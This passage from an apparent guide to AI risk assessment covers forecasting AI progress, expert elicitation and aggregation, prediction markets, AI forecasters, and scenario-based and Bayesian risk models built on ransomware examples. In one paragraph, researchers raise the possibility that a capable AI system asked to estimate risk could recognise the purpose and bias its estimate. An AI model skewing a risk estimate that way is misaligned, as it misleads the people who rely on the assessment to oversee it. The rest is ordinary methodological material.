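The largest uncertainty about the growth rate is whether AI will speed up its own development. If better models make researchers more productive, and those researchers build better models sooner, growth will accelerate. Suppose the index starts out growing by 14 points a year and that rate doubles every year. The next tier, at a score of 185, would then arrive somewhat sooner, after 7.5 months instead of 9.4, but the tier after it, at 216, would arrive much sooner, after about 19 months instead of 36.

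The evidence for acceleration is stronger than it was a year ago. According to Globaia, a website that summarises METR's assessment, METR estimated that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, saw no clear bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months, and considered the risk of even faster acceleration significant. Mowshowitz argues that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI without needing people, less than a year away. But METR changed its view of the bottlenecks several times during the assessment and acknowledged that it may have missed some.

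One possible bottleneck is judgement. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can quickly check the result, and a computer can't quickly check whether a research direction is promising. In METR's November update, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. If AI automates coding but people still choose the experiments, researchers will spend a growing share of their time on that choice, which has not sped up.

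Physical inputs are another constraint, because AI researchers that think faster do not make chip factories or power stations quicker to build. Better algorithms could reduce the need for chips, but finding and testing them takes computing power. New discoveries may also keep getting harder to make.

The two cases conflict less for the near future than for the distant one. Chips for next year's models are largely built or on order, and METR looked specifically for obstacles within 12 months. A developer should therefore give the faster rate serious weight for a tier that may be less than a year away. In the index example, it should be ready for a crossing in about five months. For a tier three years away, both the limits on chips, energy and judgement and the feedback from AI research have time to take effect, so the forecast range should widen in both directions, and a single date would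 be misleading.

A developer can also decide in advance which observations would change the rate it assumes. Two successive models well above the old trend line would support the faster rate, while delays to large data centres would support the slower rate for models a year or more away. METR's test of AI-designed evaluations is also worth following, because the argument from judgement would be much weaker if METR's researchers started using the evaluations that models design.

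## Forecasting with experts, forecasters and AI systems

Extending a trend requires a series of past measurements, and some quantities in a risk assessment have none. For example, there is no record of mass-casualty attacks planned with AI to extrapolate from. Human behaviour is also hard to extrapolate. In the ransomware example, the decision depended on how many new groups would start attacks because of the model, which no benchmark measures. One-off events, such as a new law or the theft of a model's weights, follow no trend either. In these cases, a developer has to rely on judgement from subject experts, people with a good forecasting record or, increasingly, AI systems.

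Judgement shouldn't replace evidence that the developer could collect. Jackson and colleagues, who held a workshop with 22 specialists, think the use of expert elicitation is growing partly to make up for evaluations that don't measure what risk assessors need. They add that experts struggle to give informed answers when they have no data to start from. Elicitation is therefore most useful for questions that the market, literature and incident research leaves open, and that research can serve as briefing material.

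### How a structured elicitation works

A developer might ask its security staff in a meeting how many extra ransomware groups would become active in the year after a model's release. If the most senior person speaks first, the others might adjust their answers toward that person's estimate. A structured elicitation avoids this by collecting estimates before anyone discusses them.

The organisers start with a detailed briefing that defines the question and gives every expert the same evidence. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot study on AI-assisted malware in which participants needed more detail. They asked how well the target was defended, how long the attackers had, and whether the model could solve a task every time or only once. Some had already answered on different assumptions.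 For the ransomware question, the briefing would have to define an active group and specify which other AI tools criminals have.

Each expert then makes a private estimate and writes down the reasons. One common format asks for the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and the expert's confidence that the truth lies in the range. An expert might answer 5, 15 and 8 groups, with 60% confidence. Because others will choose different confidence levels, the organisers can stretch every range to the same level, such as 80%:

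lower bound = 8 − (8 − 5) × 80/60 = 4

upper bound = 8 + (15 − 8) × 80/60 ≈ 17

This is a rule of thumb, but without it a cautious expert and an overconfident one could appear to agree.

Next, a facilitator shares the estimates and reasons with the panel, usually without names. This often exposes misunderstandings. On the easiest task in the malware pilot, one participant went from 75% to 30% after five minutes of discussion, while the other six moved by at most seven points. The participant who made the large change had probably misread the question.

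The experts then revise their estimates in private. They should change an estimate if an argument persuades them, but not merely because it is far from the others, so it helps to ask them which argument changed their mind. Finally, the organisers combine the revised estimates and keep a record of the individual ones.

Lorenz and Fritz (2026) report in *Scalable Delphi* that a three-round Delphi study typically takes three to four months and that experts may charge several hundred dollars an hour. For SaferAI's ransomware study, the researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each had to provide 50 estimates, with ranges and reasons. A developer can realistically run such studies only for the few quantities that could change its decision. It should also consider whether the experts who accept differ from those who decline.

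### Delphi, IDEA and Cooke's method

The three best-known procedures differ mainly in how experts interact and how the organisers reach a single figure.

| | Delphi | IDEA | Cooke's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact between experts | Anonymous written summaries | Open discussion between two private rounds | None needed |
| Final figure | Rounds continue until estimates converge; often the median | Average of the second-round estimates | Average weighted by performance on test questions |
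| Main strength | Status has little influence | Clears up misunderstandings quickly | Rewards demonstrated accuracy |
| Main weakness | Experts may converge without good reason | A persuasive speaker can sway a group | Needs relevant questions with known answers |

Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. IDEA, which stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate", is a modified Delphi method that doesn't aim for consensus. Both SaferAI studies, one on malware and one on ransomware, used IDEA.

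In Cooke's method, experts first answer perhaps ten test questions whose answers the organisers know. For each question, they give a median and a range that they are 90% sure contains the truth. Experts get more weight if about 90% of their ranges contain the truth and the ranges are narrow. Someone whose ranges contain only four of the ten answers would get almost no weight, because a well-calibrated expert would do that badly only about once in 7,000 tries.

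Good test questions for AI risks are scarce. Questions about last year's ransomware payments would test whether experts know about ransomware, but not whether they can judge how a new model would change it. Questions about the unpublished results of an uplift study would be better, since experts can't look up the answers.

Developers can also combine the procedures. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) cites reviews that favour using discussion together with a mathematical rule, and favour simple rules over unnecessarily complex ones. A developer without good test questions should therefore probably run IDEA with equal weights.

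### Combining the estimates

Suppose three experts put the yearly probability of a catastrophic attack at 1%, 2% and 20%. The mean is 7.7% and the median is 2%. A third option is the geometric mean of the odds, where the odds are p/(1 − p):

(1/99 × 2/98 × 20/80)^(1/3) ≈ 0.037

Converting these odds back into a probability gives 0.037/1.037, or about 3.6%. The three rules also react differently when one expert changes an answer:

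| Rule | Estimates of 1%, 2%, 20% | Highest becomes 40% | Lowest becomes 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 7.7% | 14.3% | 7.3% |
| Median | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 3.6% | 4.9% | 0.37% |

The mean is the natural choice if each expert is equally likely to be right and the developer wants to know the expected loss. For a harm of $10 billion, the mean gives about $770 million a year, while the median gives $200 million. But a single alarmed or careless expert can determine most of the mean.

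The median protects against such an error, but it doesn't reflect how worried the most worried expert is. This is a serious drawback if that expert knows something the others don't.

The geometric mean of odds compares estimates by their ratios, which suits small probabilities, where the difference between 0.1% and 1% matters more than the difference between 20% and 21%. If a finding doubles every expert's odds, the combined odds also double, whether the organisers combine the estimates before or after the finding. But one estimate close to zero can reduce the result tenfold, as in the last column, and an estimate of exactly zero makes the result zero.

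The weights given to experts can matter as much as the rule for combining their estimates. Suppose three experts estimate a risk at 1%, 2% and 20%. If their scores on test questions earned them weights of 60%, 30% and 10%, the weighted mean would be 3.2%. With the weights reversed, it would be 12.7%. The organisers should choose the rule before they see the estimates, because otherwise they could pick one that gives a convenient answer. For a severe harm, the mean is usually the safer default, provided someone has asked the expert who estimated 20% for their reasons.

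### What expert panels have estimated

The best-known estimates concern biology. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the probability of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert put the yearly risk at 0.3%, according to the abstract of *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. The median rose to 1.5% when experts assumed that models had several hypothetical capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

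That increase corresponds to at least 1,200 expected deaths a year (1.2% of 100,000). But it comes from a conditional forecast, so AI may not account for all of it. Some experts may have assumed that a world with such models would also have cheaper laboratory equipment or more people trained to use it.

Such estimates can vary widely. Parry, Williams and colleagues later surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with an excellent record on earlier questions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median estimate of the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3%, but a quarter of the panel answered 0.005% or less and another quarter answered 1% or more. The definition included accidental leaks from laboratories, and an outbreak that caused $1 trillion in damage counted even with fewer deaths. A developer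 that used 0.3% as the rate of deliberate attacks would therefore be using an estimate of a different risk.

Parry and colleagues also tested how much one piece of evidence would change people's minds. Three months later, they told the panel the results of the laboratory trial with novices, in which AI had helped less than most had predicted. Of the 65 people who replied, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Respondents expected it to rise to 0.7% if a future trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without. The range of answers narrowed considerably, but the respondents had seen one another's forecasts as well as the trial results, so some of them may simply have moved towards the group.

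*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* used historical cases and a simple model instead of relying on a panel alone. It estimated that the yearly risk of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0% if AI enabled another 10% of science and engineering graduates to plan attacks and make pathogens as complex as influenza. Its estimate of 12,000 additional expected deaths implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the work and gave similar median estimates, with high uncertainty, but they may have anchored on the estimate they were reviewing.

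In the pilot on AI-assisted malware, two discussion groups gave very different estimates, which an average would hide. Eleven experts agreed to take part, but only seven answered throughout, and the team later excluded two who had misread the question. The remaining five estimated how likely a criminal group would be to create working malware if it had a model that could solve a given hacking task. They were told to assume a 25% chance without AI. For the hardest task, the three experts in one group answered 70%, 70% and 75%, while the two in the other both answered 38%.

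The mean of these five estimates is 58%, a figure that none of the five people gave. The first group thought that a model able to solve such a task would greatly help criminals with limited skills, while the second thought that hacking challenges resemble real malware development too little to matter much. Murray and colleagues attribute the split to the groups' separate discussions, and by the fifth task even the private estimates came after four rounds of discussion. A developer with this kind of split should report both figures, then seek evidence on the disputed point, for example by running an uplift study with realistic malware tasks.

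To track broader trends, the Forecasting Research Institute surveys computer scientists, economists, technologists, superforecasters and the public every month, as described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). Asking the same people each time distinguishes changes in opinion from changes in who responds. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that ordinary expert surveys suffer from selection bias, anchoring and wording effects, problems that a fixed panel only partly avoids.

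In the spring 2026 round, the panel estimated when a majority of its members would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. AGI was defined as an affordable system that outperforms nine in ten professionals at nearly all non-physical work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance of such agreement before 2100. If it did occur by then, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The overall chance by 2050 is therefore about 40% (half of 80%).

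The panel also forecast when a model would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success. The median year was 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. The panel gave these answers in April and May 2026, before that autumn's model releases, so a developer should adjust them before using them in December.

Google DeepMind's 2024 paper on evaluations for dangerous capabilities was an early attempt to combine forecasts with a model's test results. Its forecasters predicted future capabilities and their effect on society. However, Murray and colleagues note in their pilot study that the paper measured this effect only indirectly, by asking how likely AI was to become a top concern in an opinion poll. Public concern can differ from actual harm, so that forecast is of little use in a risk model.

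### Prediction markets

In a prediction market, traders buy contracts that pay $1 if a stated event happens. A price of 30 cents implies a probability of about 30%. Anyone with better information can profit by trading, so prices tend to reflect new information quickly. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms. The forecast probabilities generally matched how often events happened, but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

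Prediction markets are especially unreliable for small probabilities. Suppose a one-year contract on a catastrophe trades at 3 cents when the true probability is 0.1%. A trader who knows this can buy the opposite contract for 97 cents and will almost certainly receive $1 a year later, a return of about 3%. If a savings account pays 4%, the trade isn't worth making, and the price stays thirty times too high. Unless the platform pays interest on the money it holds, a price below about 4 cents on such a contract is weak evidence of the true probability.

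Prediction market prices can also understate the probability of a catastrophe, because a contract that pays out afterwards may be worth little to its owner, and would be worth nothing after human extinction. Someone able to cause a smaller disaster could profit from betting on it, which gives platforms a good reason not to list such contracts.

A developer can learn more from markets on events that would come before a catastrophe and are neither rare nor disastrous. Examples include whether an open-weight model will match a given closed one by June and whether a tracker will list more than 100 ransomware groups next year. But a market with few traders may reflect one person's opinion.

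### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems have improved at forecasting quickly enough to become a practical alternative to panels for some questions. Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems, or bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bots' score relative to the professionals, where zero means equal performance:

| Season | Bots' score against professionals |
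|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The summer difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.935), but a single season can't establish equal performance. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports 95% confidence intervals for the first two seasons that extended about ten points either side of the estimate. The choice of bots also matters a great deal. A team of all 274 bots scored 12 points below the professionals, and four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot.

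Results elsewhere are similar. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) abandoned an earlier view that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, noting that bots held five of the top ten places in the summer Metaculus Cup, which is open to both humans and bots. AFP later reported that AI systems finished first and second. De Neufville works with a company that sells AI forecasts, but readers can check the rankings on the public leaderboard.

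On another test, ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found several systems statistically level with superforecasters in July 2026. However, the institute had to extrapolate from superforecasters' predictions it had last collected in 2024. Some of the test's questions also come with a current market price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that 442 forecasters scored worse than the price they were given and that none reliably beat it. A system can therefore do well on these questions by staying close to the price, which doesn't help a developer whose question has no market.

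Some earlier claims of parity were based on tests that asked models about past events. *AI forecasting in 2026* questions the reliability of such tests because information about the outcome can leak into a model's training data or search results. The Metaculus contests avoid this problem because nobody knows the answers when the bots make their forecasts.

The same models can also simulate experts. In the ransomware study, the SaferAI team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five cybersecurity specialists, each based on a description, and collected an estimate from each. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human panel's on average and never differed by more than 15%. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. When the team combined all the quantities, the human estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the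 simulated one. The simulated experts also sometimes estimated less danger from a more capable model, which is inconsistent if that model can do everything the weaker one can.

The team can't tell which panel was more accurate, but a developer that replaced its human panel with the cheaper one would have gotten a much more reassuring answer.

Lorenz and Fritz tested panels of simulated experts against known success rates of AI agents on three hacking benchmarks. They hid one result at a time and asked the panel to estimate it from the rest. The two leading models they used were off by about 4.5 to 6 percentage points on average, and their estimates had a correlation of at least 0.91 with the true results. When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the agents and benchmarks, the predictions became little better than noise, so the predictions had relied on knowledge about the agents. The simulated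 experts' plausible ranges contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, which makes them unsuitable as safety margins.

Five simulated specialists are also not five independent opinions, because one model's errors affect them all. If the errors of k experts have a correlation of ρ, their average is only as informative as this number of independent experts:

k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

At an assumed correlation of 0.8, five simulated experts provide about as much information as 1.2 independent ones, and fifty provide hardly more. Using models from different developers would help more than writing additional descriptions.

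The main advantage of simulated panels is that organisers can easily repeat them. Lorenz and Fritz traced a gap between human and simulated estimates to ambiguous wording in one question, then rewrote the question and ran it again. Doing this with people would be expensive. A developer could use simulated experts to find unclear questions before a human panel meets, or to update its estimates between meetings.

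Jackson and colleagues discuss the circularity of relying on AI systems alone to estimate risk. The system that makes the estimate is built in the same way as the model under assessment, and a more capable system might recognise what the estimate is for and bias it. Jackson and colleagues also expect policymakers to trust such estimates less than human ones, even when they are similarly accurate. At a minimum, a developer shouldn't use a model to assess its own risks, and should have people estimate a sample of the same quantities for comparison.

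### Whether short-term skill carries over to rare harms

Questions in forecasting contests are mostly about events in the next few months, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. Some of the skills that good forecasters use, such as looking up base rates, considering several explanations and changing their minds in small steps, should also help them forecast rare harms. In the survey about the laboratory trial, superforecasters predicted the results better than virologists did. The groups were small, and Parry and colleagues warn against drawing definite conclusions from one noisy result.

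However, contests barely test the ability to judge small probabilities. Many score forecasts by the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If an event has a 1% chance, a forecaster who says 0.1% will on average score only 0.00008 points worse than one who says 1%. If an event has a 70% chance, saying 60% worsens the average score by 0.01 points, over a hundred times as much. Someone could therefore win contests while being wrong by a factor of ten about every rare event.

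More data would not solve this quickly. A forecaster who answers 100 questions about events that each have a 0.3% chance of happening has a 74% chance of seeing none of them happen. Many quantities in a risk model will never have an observed answer. Lorenz and Fritz point out that the probability of a certain kind of attacker defeating a certain kind of defence depends on assumptions, and that one successful attack is compatible with a wide range of probabilities.

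Parry and colleagues provide a little direct evidence that people who predict a trial well can still disagree about the risk of a catastrophe. The 15 people who had predicted the trial best put the outbreak risk at 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for the whole panel, but the middle half of those 15 people's answers ran from 0.01% to 0.725%.

A developer can at least check whether someone's answers are consistent. A constant risk of 0.3% a year amounts to about 3% over ten years, so an expert who gives 0.3% for one year and 0.5% for a decade has not thought about both. A developer can also ask for the probability of each step in a scenario, then of the whole scenario, and check whether the answers agree. Such checks can identify unreliable answers, but a consistent forecaster may still be wrong. For rare harms, contest results justify including good forecasters and AI systems on a panel with subject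 experts, but not trusting a figure such as 0.3% to within a factor of two.

### Surveys and consultations with affected people

Members of the public can't usually estimate how likely a biological attack is, but they know things that experts don't. Surveys and consultations are most useful for finding out how people use AI, what harm it does them and which losses they consider worst.

The ransomware model measures harm in dollars, though the SaferAI team acknowledges that attacks can also cause psychological and physical harm. Patients and nurses at a hospital that had lost its records for a week could describe delayed treatment and its effects, and the developer could add these to its estimate of severity. Consulting affected people can also reveal a risk that nobody had listed, such as a scam that spreads only in a minority language.

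Surveys can show how common an opinion or experience is, but their results depend heavily on the wording and the sample. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) found that 10% of the public and 33% of AI practitioners had a favourable view of AI's long-term impact. It compares these figures with a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, in which 17% of the public and 56% of experts were favourable. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years, and 42% of the public expected it to be positive. In all three surveys, the public was less optimistic than specialists, so this difference is probably real. No single percentage reliably measures public opinion, and optimism about AI is not an estimate of its risk.

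General surveys also reach few members of small groups. A random sample of 1,000 people would include about 20 members of a group that makes up 2% of the population, and the margin of error for their answers would be about 22 percentage points. Rare experiences are even harder to measure. If one person in 1,000 has suffered a particular harm and 1% of respondents tick the wrong box, the survey will produce about ten false reports for every real one. The developer would do better to approach the group directly, through patient organisations, schools or victim support services.

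People who attend a consultation don't represent everyone, and a developer that chooses the participants can avoid its critics. An outside organisation could recruit the participants instead. The developer should also record which risk, severity estimate or safeguard it changed because of the consultation, since otherwise nobody can tell whether it had any influence.

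## Combining the evidence with evaluations in a risk model

A developer may have counts of ransomware groups, comparisons of rival models, uplift studies, expert estimates and its own evaluation scores. A risk model combines these, despite their different units, into an estimate of expected harm, which none of them provides alone.

The Code calls for state-of-the-art risk modelling, but Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on what that means for AI. They compare two proposals. SaferAI's method follows particular attacks step by step, while a method from the University of California, Berkeley, maps the wider causes of a risk as a network. Their team includes people who worked on each proposal, so the comparison is well informed but not independent.

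### How a scenario-based model works

In SaferAI's method, Murray and colleagues go through six steps:

1. They choose representative scenarios, such as ransomware against mid-sized organisations.
2. They split each scenario into the four quantities: attackers, attempts per attacker, chance of success and loss per success.
3. They estimate these quantities for a world in which attackers make little or no use of AI.
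4. They choose key risk indicators, which are measurable quantities such as benchmark scores.
5. They ask experts how each quantity would change if a model reached a given score.
6. They run a simulation that combines the estimates and their uncertainty.

For cyberattacks, the model calculates the chance of success from the probabilities of smaller steps. The team takes these steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' methods under 14 tactics, such as gaining initial access and stealing data. If an attack needs every step, the model multiplies their probabilities. If attackers can try two ways in, they need only one to work. With a 20% chance through an unpatched server and an independent 10% chance through a phishing email, they get in 28% of the time (1 − 0.8 × 0.9). If a failed attempt would alert the defenders, and attackers can therefore try only one, their chance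 is 20% at best.

Each step's probability should be conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded. Suppose a third of criminal groups are skilled enough to get into a network and then spread through it, and the rest can do neither. The probability that a group does both is one third. Multiplying one third by one third would give one ninth, which is too low. The second factor should be 100%, because every group that gets in can also spread.

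### Turning a benchmark score into a probability

To use a benchmark score in a risk model, someone has to judge how it relates to the probability of a successful attack. In their cyber study, Murray and colleagues considered two dozen benchmarks. They wanted realistic tasks that people could rank by difficulty, fixed scoring rules, and room for models to improve. Most did not meet these criteria, often because they consisted of multiple-choice questions or used a language model as the judge. The team chose Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, and BountyBench, which contains real software flaws that companies had paid people to find.

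The experts estimated how likely a criminal group with full access to a model would be to succeed at a given step if a particular task were the hardest the model could solve. A model "can solve" a task if it succeeds more than nine times out of ten. The experts made this estimate for five tasks of increasing difficulty, which gave five points on a curve relating capability to risk. If they put the chance of success at 5% for the third task and 7% for the fourth, the estimate for a model halfway between the two would be about 6%. The developer can then place a new model on the curve without consulting the experts again.

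Placing a real model on the curve is hard because models don't solve tasks in the order people expect. An OpenAI coding agent had solved five BountyBench tasks, which the team ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st of 47 in difficulty. These ranks add up to 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and adding 15 would take the total past 113, so the team treated the agent as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks. It had solved two of those and three much harder ones. The benchmark also counted a task as solved if one of three attempts worked, a much lower standard than nine in ten.

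A small discrepancy shows how much can depend on this step. The human experts had judged only some of the tasks, so the team used the hardest judged task ranked below 14th. The team reports that task's rank as 13th in the text but 16th in a table. If the table is right, the team should have used the task ranked third, and its estimate of how much the agent helped attackers is probably too high. A developer should therefore run the risk model at two or three plausible capability levels and report how much the result changes.

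### Carrying the uncertainty through

The simulation carries the uncertainty in the experts' estimates through to the result. In each round, the computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every quantity from that expert's ranges and calculates the expected yearly loss. After thousands of rounds, the developer has a distribution of losses. If the loss exceeds €1 billion in 800 of 10,000 rounds, the estimated probability of an expected yearly loss above that amount is 8%.

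Using one expert's estimates in each round preserves some of the links between them. Someone who thinks AI helps criminals a great deal will probably give high values for several quantities. Mixing one expert's estimate of the number of attempts with another's estimate of the success rate would average out these differences and make the total look too certain.

In December 2025, Murray and colleagues reported results for nine scenarios. The AI available that autumn increased the expected loss in seven of them. The largest relative increase was for phishing by amateurs. Expected losses rose further when the team assumed a model that could solve nearly every task in both benchmarks. No single quantity explained the increases across all the scenarios, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the main factor.

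In the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, AI appeared to reduce the risk, though this was probably partly an artefact of how its effect was estimated. Human experts estimated the effect only for ransomware against mid-sized organisations, and simulated experts estimated it for the other eight scenarios. The simulated experts argued that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers. They also often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which removed some of the very large losses and lowered the average even where the best guess had hardly changed.

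The human experts' distribution for mid-sized organisations had the opposite shape. Its mean lay above the middle half of the simulated outcomes, so at least three-quarters of them were below the mean, which a few very large outcomes pulled up.

The team advises against using its exact figures for decisions, and the figures are also out of date. The Cybench setting for "current" AI was based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which solved 55% of the tasks it attempted, and models have improved a great deal since. Once a model solves nearly every task, the curve has no further points, so the developer needs a harder benchmark and another round of elicitation.

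### An illustrative ransomware calculation

The figures below are invented to show the method. They are not estimates of real losses.

| Quantity | Main evidence | Without AI | With open-weight rivals | With rivals and the new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active groups | Trackers, expert estimates | 40 | 45 | 50 |
| Attempts per group per year | Court cases, literature, expert estimates | 25 | 30 | 35 |
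| Chance of success | Incident data, evaluations mapped by experts | 4% | 5% | 6% |
| Loss per success | Insurance claims, victim surveys | €2m | €2m | €2m |
| Successful attacks per year | | 40 | 67.5 | 105 |
| **Expected yearly loss** | | **€80m** | **€135m** | **€210m** |

In this table, AI as a whole adds €130 million a year to losses (210 − 80). Open-weight rivals already account for €55 million of that, so the new model's marginal contribution is €75 million (210 − 135). It is therefore correct to say either that the new model raises losses by 56% (from €135 million) or that AI has raised them by 163% (from €80 million).

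The calculation can also show what a safeguard would achieve. Suppose the developer could stop the model from helping with break-ins, keeping the chance of success at 5%, but not from helping groups organise more attacks. The yearly loss would be €175 million (50 × 35 × 5% × €2 million). The safeguard would prevent €35 million of the €75 million in marginal harm, leaving more than half of it.

The answer depends on whether €2 million is the average loss or only the most likely one. For quantities without a natural upper limit, Murray and colleagues use a distribution whose mean is:

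mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

If losses range from €1 million to €9 million and €2 million is the most likely value, the mean is €3 million. Using the mean instead of the most likely value raises all the totals by half and brings the marginal increase to €112.5 million. Multiplying best guesses therefore tends to understate the expected loss when the high values are much further from the best guess than the low ones.

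### Updating the estimate with a Bayesian network

A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each node is an uncertain quantity and each arrow shows that one quantity influences another. Each node has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the nodes that point to it. When someone enters an observation at one node, software recalculates the probabilities at the others.

The Berkeley paper *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* proposes using Bayesian networks to judge whether a model has crossed a risk threshold. The nodes would cover the model's capabilities, attackers' behaviour, defences and how people deploy the model, and a final node might have states from "low" to "intolerable". Murray and colleagues also use a Bayesian network for their calculations. The main difference is that they model the steps of one attack in detail, while the Berkeley network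 would cover the factors that affect many attacks.

A small network for the ransomware example needs one main node, which represents whether the new model gives attackers strong or weak help. The developer initially puts the probability of strong help at 25%. Attempts stay at 35 per group and losses at €2 million.

| | Strong help | Weak help |
|---|---|---|
| Active groups | 62 | 46 |
| Chance of success per attempt | 9% | 5% |
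| Expected yearly loss | €391m | €161m |
| Chance that the model passes a simulated attack test | 90% | 30% |

These values average to the 50 groups and 6% success rate used earlier. But the expected loss is €218 million (25% × 391 + 75% × 161), slightly more than the €210 million above, because the number of groups and the success rate are now high at the same time.

Suppose the model passes the test. Bayes' rule gives the new probability of strong help:

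(0.25 × 0.9) / (0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.3) = 0.225 / 0.45 = 50%

The expected loss rises to €276 million. If the model had failed the test, the probability would have dropped to 4.5% and the expected loss to €171 million. A single test result changes both the estimated number of groups and the success rate because they depend on the same node.

Evidence from outside the model can change the developer's estimate of the success rate in the same way, even if the developer has observed no attacks. Suppose researchers then find criminals paying for access to the model on underground forums, which the developer considers three times as likely if the help is strong as if it is not. The odds that the help is strong rise from 1:1 to 3:1, which raises the probability to 75% and the expected loss to €333 million.

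A single node can also combine experts' opinions with field data. The Berkeley team suggests treating an expert's estimate as a certain number of cases, much like the prior years in the estimate of incident rates. If an expert's 10% counts as 2 successes in 20 attempts, and incident data later show 6 successes in 30, the combined estimate is 8 in 50, or 16%.

### What the two methods handle badly

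Scenario-based models can't easily handle an entirely new kind of attack, because the baseline number of attackers is zero and any multiple of zero is still zero. They also treat each step as either a success or a failure, but a real attacker may steal only half the files, or get in but leave traces that help the defenders later. Estimating the parameters of one scenario can take experts up to a month of part-time work.

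Larger networks can represent more influences, but they quickly become hard to fill in. A yes-or-no node with five yes-or-no causes needs 32 probabilities, and one with ten causes needs 1,024. Experts would have to estimate most of these for combinations of causes they have never seen. Standard networks also can't contain loops. If more attacks lead companies to improve their defences, which then reduces attacks, the developer has to represent this with separate nodes for each month or year.

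Both methods need new data over time, and their arrows or steps may also need revising if attackers have changed how they work. The Berkeley team also warns that reports from security companies, a major source for baselines, may exaggerate threats that the companies sell protection against.

Jackson and colleagues recommend using several imperfect risk models rather than one supposedly complete one. Two models' estimates of yearly losses might differ by a factor of five, but both might predict that restricting access to an AI would prevent more harm than filtering the AI's answers. That shared result can be enough to choose a safeguard, unless both models rely on the same experts and incident data.

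### Counting one source twice

Double counting often happens when one piece of evidence seems relevant to two quantities. Suppose a threat report finds that groups using one kind of AI tool each complete 20% more successful attacks. One analyst raises the number of attempts by 20%, and another raises the chance of success by 20%. An estimate of €135 million should rise to €162 million, but it rises to €194 million because the increase is applied twice (1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44).

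The error can also make a risk look smaller. If experts have already accounted for antivirus software in their estimates for each step, multiplying by a separate 50% chance of evading it would wrongly halve the result. To avoid this, Murray and colleagues sometimes leave out evasion as a step or set its probability to 100%.

In a Bayesian network, counting the same evidence twice makes the developer too confident. If two articles describe the same forum research and an analyst enters them as separate findings, the odds of strong help come out at 9:1 instead of 3:1, and the expected loss at €368 million instead of €333 million. Checking the source log before each update would prevent this.

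### When everything depends on one capability

Most current risk models treat their parameters as independent, but Jackson and colleagues consider this assumption rarely justified. For example, an AI model that writes better malicious code is probably also better at helping that code avoid detection. Specifying every dependence takes a lot of work, because even ten parameters form 45 pairs.

Leaving out the links between the estimates can hide most of the danger. In the ransomware example, suppose the number of groups, the number of attempts and the chance of success each have a 10% chance of being double the estimate because the tests missed something. The table compares the case where these three errors are independent with the case where a single hidden capability doubles all three quantities at once.

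| Expected yearly loss | Probability if errors are independent | Probability if one capability drives all three |
|---|---|---|
| €210m | 72.9% | 90% |
| €420m | 24.3% | 0% |
| €840m | 2.7% | 0% |
| €1,680m | 0.1% | 10% |
| **Mean** | **€280m** | **€357m** |

Each quantity has the same range and probabilities in both columns, but a loss of €1.68 billion is 100 times as likely if the errors share a cause. The median is €210 million in both cases, so a developer that looked only at the median would miss this difference.

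Murray and colleagues reduce the problem by making many of the estimates depend on the same benchmark scores, but this only covers capabilities that the benchmarks detect. They also acknowledge that they did not model how a higher chance of success would affect the number of criminals who want to take part.

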